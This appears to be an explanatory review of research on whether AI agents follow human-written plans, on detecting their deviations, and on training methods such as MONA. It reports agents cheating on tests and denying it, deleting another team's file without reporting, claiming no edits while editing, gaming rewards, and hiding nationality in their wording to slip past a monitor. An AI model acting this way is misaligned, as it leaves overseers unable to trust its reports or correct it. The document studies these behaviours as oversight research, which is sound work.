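Little research appears to have tested whether training can make executors follow people's plans more closely. Such training would need plans that go against the model's habits and a reward for following them. The choice of reward would matter, because a model learns to produce whatever is rewarded. For example, a model trained on Liu and colleagues' compliance formula could learn to write reproduction tests that check nothing.

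## How can deviations be detected?

A company with thousands of runs can't read every trajectory to check whether its agents followed their plans. Automatic methods instead compare the plan with the agent's actions, the results of those actions, or the agent's account of what it did.

### Labelling each action with a phase

Liu and colleagues used software that labels each of a coding agent's actions with a phase and compares the sequence of labels with the plan. This works only if the plan has few phases and the record makes each action's purpose clear. Code that the agent writes and runs on the spot is hard to label, so the software searches it for signs of a test, such as assertions (lines that state what a result should be) or imported testing tools. It could miss a test that only prints a number for the agent to inspect.

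On the 320 actions that two of the researchers also labelled, without seeing the software's labels, agreement among the three was 0.99, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

This was an easy case because the phases are broad and the rules that separate them depend on visible events, such as whether the agent has edited the program yet. The sample made it easier still. For each of the four models, the researchers picked 20 runs and took the first action in each phase. This gives 320 actions only if all 80 runs contained all four phases, but GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. The sample therefore seems to have left out runs with a missing phase, which are the runs a detector is supposed to find.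 It also left out everything an agent did in a phase after its first action. The result shows that the software identifies phases such as patching the way people do, but not that it would detect a reproduction test that checks nothing.

### Matching steps to actions by rules

Detecting deviations from a finer plan, with steps such as "take the mug from the countertop", requires matching individual steps to individual actions. Oota and colleagues' order checker does this, but someone has to write separate matching rules for each kind of environment.

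Two people also judged 100 of the household runs. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.35. They agreed on 71 runs, but their kappa implies that about 55 of those agreements could be expected by chance. On the runs by Qwen3.6, their kappa was 0.19. Better rules can't fix this low agreement, because the people didn't agree on what counts as following the plan.

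In one of the study's example runs, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one. The agent reached for the second pillow right after taking the first, put the first on the sofa, then went back and took the second. Readers could disagree about whether the early attempt was a mistake in the order or a harmless extra action. The checker allows extra actions, so it would not fail the run for that attempt alone.

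The checker also does not test whether an action worked. In the billing example, a backup command that stopped with an error would still match "back up the old database".

### Testing the result of a step

A condition test examines the environment instead of the list of actions. After step 2 of the billing plan, a script could confirm that a backup file exists, dates from today and contains 80,000 records. This lets the agent make the backup by any method. But someone has to decide beforehand what each step should leave behind, and some steps, such as reading the code before editing it, leave nothing to check.

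A check written in ordinary code returns the same result for the same input, so its reliability depends on how well its condition shows that the step was completed. For example, a script that checks only whether a file named "backup" exists would accept an empty file.

Many results are too varied for a simple script to check, so Aghzal and colleagues used a model. After their web agent worked on a subgoal, they used gpt-5-nano to check, from the page and the action history, whether the intended effects had occurred. If they hadn't, the agent tried again, and repeated failures triggered replanning. In the task about the Great Escape amusement park, this check correctly detected that the agent had never managed to select the park.

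The researchers agreed with 41 of 50 such checks, or 82%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 90%. If errors are independent, all the checks would be correct about 55% of the time for a plan with three subgoals, and about 30% of the time for a plan with six. A stronger model than gpt-5-nano would probably do better.

The 82% also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. A missed failure lets the agent continue from a wrong state, while a false alarm makes it repeat a step it has finished, which could place an order twice. In the main version of the test, the history the checker read included the agent's stated reason for each action, so the check was not fully independent of the agent's own account.

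### Asking a second model to judge the run

A model judge reads the plan and the trajectory much as a person would and needs no matching rules, but it must have access to the plan. Jia and colleagues left out their adherence judge for two of their three sets of runs because those agents had not written their plans into the record. This problem does not arise when a person supplies the plan.

The Goal-Plan-Action evaluation framework uses a separate judge for each question about a run. The main test covered 59 runs in which an agent wrote its own plans for answering research questions. Human annotators had found 281 errors in these runs, and the researchers classed 65 of them as failures to follow the plan.

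The adherence judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, found 58 of the 65 errors, a recall of 89%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 52%. Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to the small number of adherence errors and partly to gaps in the annotations, since their judges sometimes flagged real errors that the annotators had missed.

The published scores suggest another explanation. They fit a count over only the 281 annotated errors, in which the judge flagged 111, of which 53 were errors of some other kind. If the scores were calculated this way, the 52% shows that the judge mixes up types of error. It doesn't show how often the judge would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong, which a company would need to know to predict its false alarms.

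On a three-point scale for adherence, the judge gave the same score as a person in 86.4% of runs. Its scores also changed little when it scored the same records five times (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 means identical scores), though it could still have made the same mistake each time.

Six specialised judges together found 95% of the 281 errors, while a single all-purpose judge found about 54%. The gap was widest for minor errors, where the specialised judges found 81% and the single judge found less than a third. However, this comparison doesn't count false alarms, which six judges have more chances to raise than one.

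The figures also depend on who grades the judges' work. For errors in tool calls, one judge's detection rate was 96.9% when people graded its work and 78.6% when a model did. None of these tests used a human-supplied plan. An agent's own plan may be easier to compare with the trajectory because it uses the agent's vocabulary.

### Asking the agent

Asking the agent which steps it completed takes almost no effort and needs no access to the environment. The answer is useful only if the agent has an accurate record of what it did and reports it truthfully. In a long run, the software may have condensed the early history, so an agent could mistakenly report a backup it never made. An agent's statements can also contradict its edits while it is still working.

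Some agents deny what they have done. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each task had clear rules and a defined path to the solution, but all five models took shortcuts or broke the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. AISI calls this "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but warns that it could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

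*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. A catalogue of known incidents can't show how common they are, but it shows that false reports happen outside a single set of tests.

An agent's report is therefore useful mainly when it admits a deviation. If the agent reports that it skipped the backup, someone can act on that at once, but the company still has to check a report that every step was completed.

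### Raising an alarm during the run

Jia and colleagues' judges evaluate runs after they finish. This is enough to decide whether to trust an agent next time, but too late to stop it from damaging a database.

Some deviations can be detected earlier than others. A monitor can detect an added or substituted action as soon as the agent proposes it. It can detect an omitted step only when the agent starts a later one, because until then the agent might still perform the missing step. In the billing plan, the alarm for a missing backup has to come after the agent proposes the copying command and before the software runs it.

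Phase labels take so little computation that they can be updated after every action, and condition tests can run after every step, as in the web agent of Aghzal and colleagues. Model judges can run at intervals. In Liu and colleagues' separate work on monitoring, a stronger model reviewed coding agents every five steps, though its mistaken advice sometimes misled them.

The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are wrong. Jia and colleagues consider their adherence judge suitable for debugging in which a person reviews every flag, because it finds most errors but also flags a lot that isn't an adherence error. Automatically stopping a run at every flag would interrupt a lot of acceptable work. A missing backup file is much firmer evidence of a deviation, and pausing before copying causes little disruption.

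### Which alarms matter

Even an accurate detector can raise so many alarms that people stop reading them. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times. The agent deviates from its plan in 300 runs, but the deviation matters in only 15. In the other 285, the agent might have read an extra file or merged two small steps. The detector catches 90% of deviations, whether or not they matter, and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant runs. It would flag about 305 runs, and only about 14 of them would contain a deviation that matters.

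- Correct alarms: 0.90 × 300 = 270
- False alarms: 0.05 × 700 = 35
- All alarms: 305
- Alarms that matter: 0.90 × 15 = 13.5

Nearly nine in ten of the 305 alarms are correct, but only 13 or 14 of them matter, or about one in 23. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 51 hours. Removing every false alarm would hardly help, since 270 would remain and only about one in 20 of those would matter. Most of the correct alarms don't matter because the company set the detector to flag every deviation.

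It is better for the plan's author to mark in advance the steps the agent may not skip or change. Suppose the detector checks only those steps, and 40 of the 1,000 runs deviate at one of them, including 12 of the 15 that matter.

| What the detector watches | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Alarms that matter | Important deviations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 5% | 305 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
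| Marked steps | 5% | 84 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Marked steps, with a test of the result | 1% | 46 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

About one alarm in eight now points to an important deviation, and nearly one in four would if a test of the result cut false alarms to 1%. But the company misses about four important deviations instead of one or two, mostly because three of them occurred at unmarked steps. Marking steps therefore works best when the plan's author knows which steps are risky.

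Grouping similar alarms would also save time. GPT-5 mini tends to skip the reproduction phase, which could set off hundreds of alarms, but the company would need to decide only once whether this is acceptable. An alarm should also show where in the record the deviation occurred. Jia and colleagues' adherence judge located 86% of the adherence errors correctly.

Checking what the detector misses is harder. In the example, 695 runs raise no alarm. If someone read 50 of these, chosen at random, they would find about two deviations and most likely none that mattered. The company would learn more by planting deviations. It could take records of compliant runs, remove or alter a marked step in each, and count how many the detector flags.

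### What happens inside a step

An agent can go through every phase of a plan in order and still do something within a phase that the plan's author would not have allowed. Phase labels and step matching can't detect this because they record only that a step took place, not how the agent carried it out.

Tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup, show that the problem occurs in practice. The company gave agents ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which they cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This run would have matched a plan to list the files, delete some and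 confirm that there was more space.

The rates below, from December 2026, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal's article. Each is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

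Gray Swan did not give the agents plans, so these rates don't measure deviation from a plan and can't show whether a plan would have made cheating more or less common. The rates are also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The low rates at the top of the table are good news, but they make cheating harder to find. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in a company's own work, eight of every 1,000 runs would involve cheating. A detector with the error rates in the earlier example would catch about seven of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

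To find such cases, a person or a judge must examine what the agent did within each step. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit in which the security company Dreadnode individually examined all 1,518 trajectories from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three versions of the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of other logs had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and in 3.4% of successful ones. Those logs covered different models and conditions, so closer reading may explain only part of the gap.

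Under the strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned of automatic failure, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the software that ran the test. Checking only for web searches would have made the instructions look more effective than they were.

### The three billing runs again

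The methods would have given different results on the three invented runs of the billing plan.

| Method | Lost payments | Missing backup | Invented tax numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase labels | No alarm | Alarm if the backup is a phase of its own | No alarm |
| Matching steps to actions | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Testing results | Alarm only if a test looks for new payments | Alarm if a test looks for the backup | Alarm only if a test compares the tax numbers with the old records |
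| Model judge of adherence | No alarm | Probably an alarm | Possibly an alarm, if the judge reads the copying script |
| The agent's report | Useful only if the agent noticed the payments | Useful only if the agent admits the omission | Useful only if the agent says where the numbers came from |

The missing backup is the easiest to catch. An adherence method should not flag the lost payments, since the agent did not deviate from the plan. A judge of the plan itself might have flagged before the run that payments made during the move could be lost. Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge found 10 of the 14 errors of this kind in their test, though only 37% of its flags were correct.

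A short script could detect the invented tax numbers by checking whether every tax number in the new database also appears in the old one. But somebody would have to think of writing it, and an author who foresaw the problem could have told the agent to leave missing numbers blank. A model judge could catch the mistake without anyone foreseeing it, but only if it has access to the copying script and recognises the made-up numbers as a problem.

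## When should an agent depart from its plan?

In the lost-payments run, the agent followed the billing plan exactly, and the company still sent reminders to people who had paid. An employee doing the same job might have noticed the 60 new payments and delayed the switch to the new database, a deviation the plan's author would have welcomed.

People write plans before they know what the work will reveal, so an agent that follows a plan exactly can defeat the author's purpose. When the agent finds that a step no longer makes sense, it can carry out the step anyway, change the plan, or stop and ask.

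### The case for adapting

By step 3 of the billing plan, the agent has seen the database, whereas the author wrote the plan partly by guessing. Web agents completed more tasks when they could replan after exploring a site, and GPT-5 mini seems to have lost little by skipping bug reproduction on easy issues. Stopping to ask about every surprise is also impractical, because a job left to run overnight will be unfinished in the morning, and an owner who has to settle every detail might as well do the work.

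The work can also change while the agent is doing it. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved coding agents' state partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change, such as an edit by a colleague or a change to a tool or the goal. It used 120 changes, each introduced at nine different points.

All 17 systems did worse after the changes. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67.4% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones. It succeeded in both continuations of a pair about 20 percentage points less often when the change came late in the run than when it came early. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a colleague had added during the run, and all 39 original tests still passed.

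The changed continuations often had to pass extra checks, such as preserving the colleague's work, so part of the drop reflects a stricter standard. The agents also had tasks rather than step-by-step plans. Still, the results show why agents need to adapt and how often they fail to. Letting an agent depart from its plan is less useful if the agent tends to miss what has changed.

### The case for stopping to ask

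If an agent may depart from its plan whenever it thinks the author would approve, the plan controls the agent only where it already agrees with the plan. For example, an auditor asks for a backup partly because whoever copies the data may think it unnecessary. An agent that skips the backup because it seems unnecessary defeats the purpose of the step, even if its reasoning looks sensible.

An agent also can't resolve some conflicts by investigating further, such as one over whether to keep the accounts of customers who left ten years ago. Asking a person takes a few minutes, whereas the company may be unable to undo a deletion.

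*Take It From Here* (2026), which tests coding agents on taking over existing projects, requires the agent to ask before acting unless the evidence it can see determines what the result should be. Its questions should be specific, and the answers should resolve what is unclear.

Both cases assume that the agent notices the problem. They differ on how well it can judge what the plan's author would want and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

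### Following instructions that are out of date

An agent may notice a problem and still not act on it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions. In one, the instructions were to report messages with `print`, but all the existing code used logging, a more structured method. Such mismatches arise when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never been changed after they were added.

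The researchers had two agents, Claude Code (running on Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running on GPT-6 Sol), add a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. For every pair of conventions, each one was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's general tendency to use logging, for example, could not explain the results.

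When the file and the code conflicted, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

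Xu and Wu then instructed the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation differed from it, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. They did this by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
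| Runs that reported a conflict, Claude Code | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that reported a conflict, Codex | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

This is unusually strong evidence of responsiveness, because one sentence changed most of the agents' choices without anyone first having to find the outdated lines.

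Xu and Wu attribute the agents' original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. The sentence reversed the outcome because it was also an instruction.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A more direct test would be to present the same file as tool output and check whether agents stop obeying it. Saebo and colleagues also found that comments in code could lead agents to break an explicit rule, so the ranking isn't absolute.

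In all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. If a team had just decided to replace `print` with logging, and had updated the file before converting the old code, the agent would see the same kind of conflict, and the added sentence would lead it to write `print`. The sentence gives the agent the user's decision about which source to trust, but does not help it work out which one is out of date.

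Claude Code's original behaviour is defensible for an agent that can't tell whether to depart from its plan, because it followed the written instruction and told the user about the conflict. Codex's failure to report the conflict was worse for control than its obedience, since the user would have had no reason to check the file.

### Agents that kept editing

An instruction can also stop being useful. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java programs that were already fairly clean and asked them ten times in a row to refactor each one (tidy the code without changing what it does). A model played the user and could not name anything to change or give a reason. The experiment covered five models and 3,000 turns.

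The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns. On the 50 short programs in the set, Claude Opus 4.8 first did this after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until about the tenth. Before they first stopped editing, the five models had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the programs originally contained. Most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first turn.

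An agent that stopped editing could start again. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to reach a turn without an edit, but on the short programs it then made changes totalling nearly seven times the programs' original length, more than any other model.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents sometimes indicated that no change was needed but edited the code in the same turn. When Claude Opus 4.8 indicated that no change was needed, it still edited the code 24.3% of the time on the short programs and 71.7% of the time on the ten larger ones, which were student coursework.

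These percentages are less certain than the line counts because the researchers identified the statements with a keyword search of the agents' replies and reasoning. When they tested the search, they counted a match as a false alarm if the agent had edited the code in that turn, which was true of 28% of matches. But the study counts those same turns as contradictions, so the test can't distinguish an agent that contradicted itself from one that used a matching phrase in passing, perhaps by praising one part of the code before editing another.

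Some of the editing was also obedience, since the user asked for more refactoring every time. Jiang and colleagues made the user deliberately demanding, and few real users would repeat an empty request ten times. An agent that refuses a direct request is overriding its user, which may be no better for control than complying. In 275 turns (9% of the total), the agent more usefully made no edit and asked for a concrete goal.

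A mismatch between what an agent says and what it edits is a problem under any rule about deviation. For example, if a plan's author lets the agent depart from the plan and report it afterwards, the author relies on the report being true.

### Requirements that arrive after the work has begun

Sometimes the plan goes out of date because its author changes it. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructed programming tasks from developers' real conversations with agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, the requirements drew on at least one message after the first.

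A September 2026 study, *Requirements After the First Edit*, measured how much work such changes undo. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's site, describes its design and results. The researchers used 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions by open-source developers, and replayed the agents' edits to recover the code as it stood when each new requirement arrived. Two models identified the requirements. The researchers compared the five edits after each new requirement with the edits after similar moments in the same session when none had arrived.

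After a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 lines otherwise, a ratio of 1.96 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three-quarters of the lines they removed had survived at least three earlier edits, so this was mostly settled work. With stricter matching, the ratio fell to 1.66, and the interval (0.97 to 2.71) included no difference. The line counts are also rough, because they can count moved or reformatted code as deleted.

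The study also included a controlled experiment in which agents received a constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late changed 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for those that had it from the start, and their final code passed slightly fewer tests (92.9% against 95.0%). But one of the two agents changed fewer lines in total when the constraint came late, so delay doesn't always increase the total work.

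Warning agents that a constraint was coming did not measurably reduce the rework. Rework was 0.16 lines higher with the warning, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.06, which the study treats as inconclusive. The warning gave no information about what the constraint would be, so it is hard to see how an agent could have prepared for it.

Of the late requirements whose origin the researchers could classify, 82.1% came from the user's preferences and 16.0% from seeing what the agent had built. According to Vaughan's site, users could nearly always have stated their preferences at the start. That may be too strong, because people often discover a preference only when they have to choose. Still, the large share that came from preferences suggests that an agent couldn't have found most of these requirements by studying the code, which supports asking the user.

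How an author revises the plan matters too. *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's site, reports that more than a third of the runs that succeeded when the agent got the whole specification at once failed when it got an equivalent specification through a series of revisions. An author who changes several steps of a plan would probably do better to send the agent a complete new version than a series of corrections.

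### Planning while writing

Writers face the same problem when a story moves away from its outline. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced *WriteHERE*, a system that plans as it writes instead of finishing the outline first. It begins with a single task, such as writing a report, and splits it into smaller tasks of three types: finding information, reasoning about the content, and writing text. For stories, it used only the last two types. When a task is small enough, the system carries it out immediately. It holds back tasks that depend on the result until the result is ready, and can then split them based on what it has already written. The plan for chapter 5 can therefore take account of an event that the model invented in chapter 2.

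Xiong and colleagues compared WriteHERE with a version of it that made its entire plan in one step, and with Agents' Room, in which several models plan the whole story before others write it. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge pairs of stories and converted the results into scores, where higher is better.

| System | Overall score with GPT-4o | Overall score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
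| Single call, no plan | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| WriteHERE, without task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |

Xiong and colleagues compared WriteHERE with Agents' Room on stories written at several lengths. The two systems tied on more than half of the stories at 2,000 words, but WriteHERE's advantage grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words. WriteHERE also did better on research reports. When it used GPT-4o, another model rated its reports 4.79 out of 5 for depth, compared with 4.30 for STORM, a system that writes from a fixed outline.

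When the researchers removed the task types, WriteHERE's stories scored below those of the version with a fixed plan, so mixing planning with writing wasn't enough by itself. Part of WriteHERE's advantage may also come from having a more detailed plan rather than a flexible one. Splitting tasks repeatedly produces a finer plan than planning in one step, and DOC's stories improved with a finer outline that was fixed in advance. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make WriteHERE split every task fully before it wrote anything.

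Models wrote all the plans in these tests, and no one had a stake in whether the stories kept to them. The results are evidence that a flexible outline can lead to better text, at least with models from 2024. But a human author who gave up a fixed outline for WriteHERE's approach would lose the chance to read and correct most of the plan before the writing starts, because WriteHERE creates most of it during the writing.

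### Three rules a plan's author can set

A plan's author can tell the agent never to deviate, to deviate and report it, or to stop and ask. These rules take different amounts of people's time.

| Rule | Human time | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Never deviate | Most of it before the run, when the author has to foresee problems | The author decides the steps, but a mistake in the plan goes through |
| Deviate and report | Reading reports and undoing bad changes | The author finds out afterwards and depends on an honest report |
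| Stop and ask | Answering questions, while the work waits | The author decides every conflict that the agent raises |

The closest test of the rule **"never deviate"** comes from software that fixes a program before the agent looks at its task. Foerster and colleagues' agents completed far fewer computer tasks with this design. Claude Code introduces instruction files with a similar written rule, telling the model that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". It still followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, so even emphatic wording left some decisions to the model.

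**Deviate and report** is in effect what Xu and Wu tested, with good results, but in a narrow form. The user had already decided which source should take precedence, so the agents only had to recognise the conflict. Letting an agent depart from the plan whenever the plan's purpose seems to require it would demand much more judgement, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. Xu and Wu also counted a reply as a report if it named any conflict, so a reply that left out several others could have passed.

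Several studies have tested the option to **stop and ask**. Jiang and colleagues cite Ambig-SWE, a set of programming tasks with information removed, where agents often didn't notice that something was missing but recovered much of the lost performance when they asked. But in *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents question a client before building new software, they stopped asking after fully uncovering only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, concludes that agents can't reliably limit their questions to those worth interrupting the user for. It measures how much each question improves performance but doesn't assign a value to the user's time.

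A simple calculation shows when asking is worth that price. Let q be the chance that the agent's departure is what the author would have wanted, D the time needed to repair a wrong departure, and A the extra time that a question takes compared with reading a report. Asking saves time on average when

(1 − q) × D > A

Suppose the agent meets a conflict in 100 runs of the billing plan and would handle 80 of them as the company wants. Reading a report takes two minutes and answering a question takes five, so asking takes 300 minutes more than reporting and prevents 20 wrong departures. Asking saves time overall if those departures would take more than 15 minutes each to repair, on average. Renaming a column back takes less than that, but restoring a deleted table could take days or be impossible.

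The calculation covers only the conflicts that the agent notices. If the agent overlooks 40 of the 100 conflicts, it will carry out the plan as written in those 40 runs, whichever rule the author chose.

An author can set different rules for different steps of the plan. In the billing plan, the agent should never skip the backup, and if the disk is full it should stop and ask. During the copying step, it could leave missing tax numbers blank and report how many there were, since someone can fill them in later. Before the switch in step 5, it should stop if anything in the old database has changed since the copy. The software can enforce that last rule with a simple comparison of the two databases, so the stop doesn't have to depend on the agent noticing the new payments.

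## Would human plans keep control of agents more capable than their authors?

Stopping the billing move when new payments arrive helps because people at the company know what the payments mean and what to do about them. Control is harder when the agent understands the work better than the plan's author. The agent might propose a way of moving the records that nobody at the company would have thought of, and nobody could tell whether the idea was clever or harmful.

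Human plans would arguably matter most with agents more capable than the people who wrote the plans. An agent that chooses its own strategy can use early actions to prepare for later ones, for example by weakening a check that its work will have to pass. If people choose the strategy and the agent only fills in short steps, it has less room to pursue its own goals over a long task. People can also inspect the strategy before the work begins.

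### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made an early version of this argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought was building an AI research assistant, and one of their examples is finding out whether to take iron supplements by clarifying the question, searching for papers, screening each one for relevance and bias, and summarising those that remain. People can demonstrate each of these short tasks to a system and judge how well it does them without knowing the final answer.

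Training on final results is risky, in their view, because people can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in for it. For a capable enough system, tampering with the measurement may be easier than doing the work. If people instead judge each step by whether it makes sense, the system has no final score to game.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that either a person or the system could write the plan for dividing up the task, and that having the system do it would scale better. People would then have to check the system's plan to keep the control that a human-authored plan is meant to give.

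*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) criticised a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky. In Karnofsky's version, the agent thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. People audit some proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit trains only the thinking behind that one step. Byrnes pointed out that a process nobody sees produces every visible step. The agent could think privately for five hours before proposing an email, and the proposal would still count as one step.

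Byrnes agreed that the scheme would stop training from rewarding an agent for small harmful actions in the world that happened to improve its results. But Byrnes doubted that such an agent could get much done, and thought it might still acquire dangerous long-term goals. These conclusions assume that future AI will learn somewhat as a brain does, and Byrnes warned that they might not hold for language models.

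### How MONA works

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses "process supervision" in a narrower sense, to mean feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. Such feedback doesn't remove the incentive to game the final result if training also rewards that result. The model can learn steps that look good and also set up a high score later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that removes this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a, in situation s, with the highest value of

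r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

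In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the difficult cases. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the program then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the point for correctness, so the agent gains nothing from making the tests trivial, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick. But MONA doesn't reward thoroughness either, unless the overseer values it.

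The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval but not its later reward or approval.

MONA changes what an agent is rewarded for during training, while putting a plan in the prompt does not change training. An agent trained to get the best final score by any route may treat a human plan as one more obstacle. MONA involves no written plan, though, and would make an agent follow one only if the overseer approved of steps because they were in the plan.

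### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on two tasks with two steps each. They used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. On the programming task, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA's programs earned less reward in training but did better on those tests.

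The other task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The agent first rewrote each application with the nationality left out, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA agent scored about 70%, as expected if it ignored nationality.

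A third experiment used a simple grid world to study longer runs. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and the run ended when a camera detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and score twice. MONA did not, but the agent learned the trick once the researchers had training count rewards from enough steps ahead. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, training had to count rewards from further ahead for the agent to do the task well, but it could still succeed without cheating over a range of these settings.

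In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data released for a neural-network version of this experiment. The agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original agents were trained for about a million, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the overseer.

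The way the overseer arrives at its approval matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer asks about a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Would it help me finish the task my own way? | Limits the agent to steps that fit the overseer's own strategy |
| Does it look useful, if the agent carries on from here? | The overseer may misjudge the step |
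| What does a stronger forecaster predict? | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| What score do I get if I finish the task from here? | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the trick |
| What score does the agent get if it finishes in a simulator? | Close to ordinary training |
| What score does the agent get in reality? | The same as ordinary training |

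A human-authored plan is closest to the first method, because its author has already decided how to finish the task. The main experiments used the second method, where the overseer only has to recognise a good step. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the resulting score as the approval, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

### Steps that are long tasks

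Short steps limit an agent only if they stay short, and models can now complete single tasks that would take a person many hours. "Copy the records into the new database" is one line of the billing plan, but a capable agent could do a great deal while carrying it out. MONA has the same limitation. In some training runs, the programming agent wrote, in a single step, a long list of if-statements that returned the expected answer to each test.

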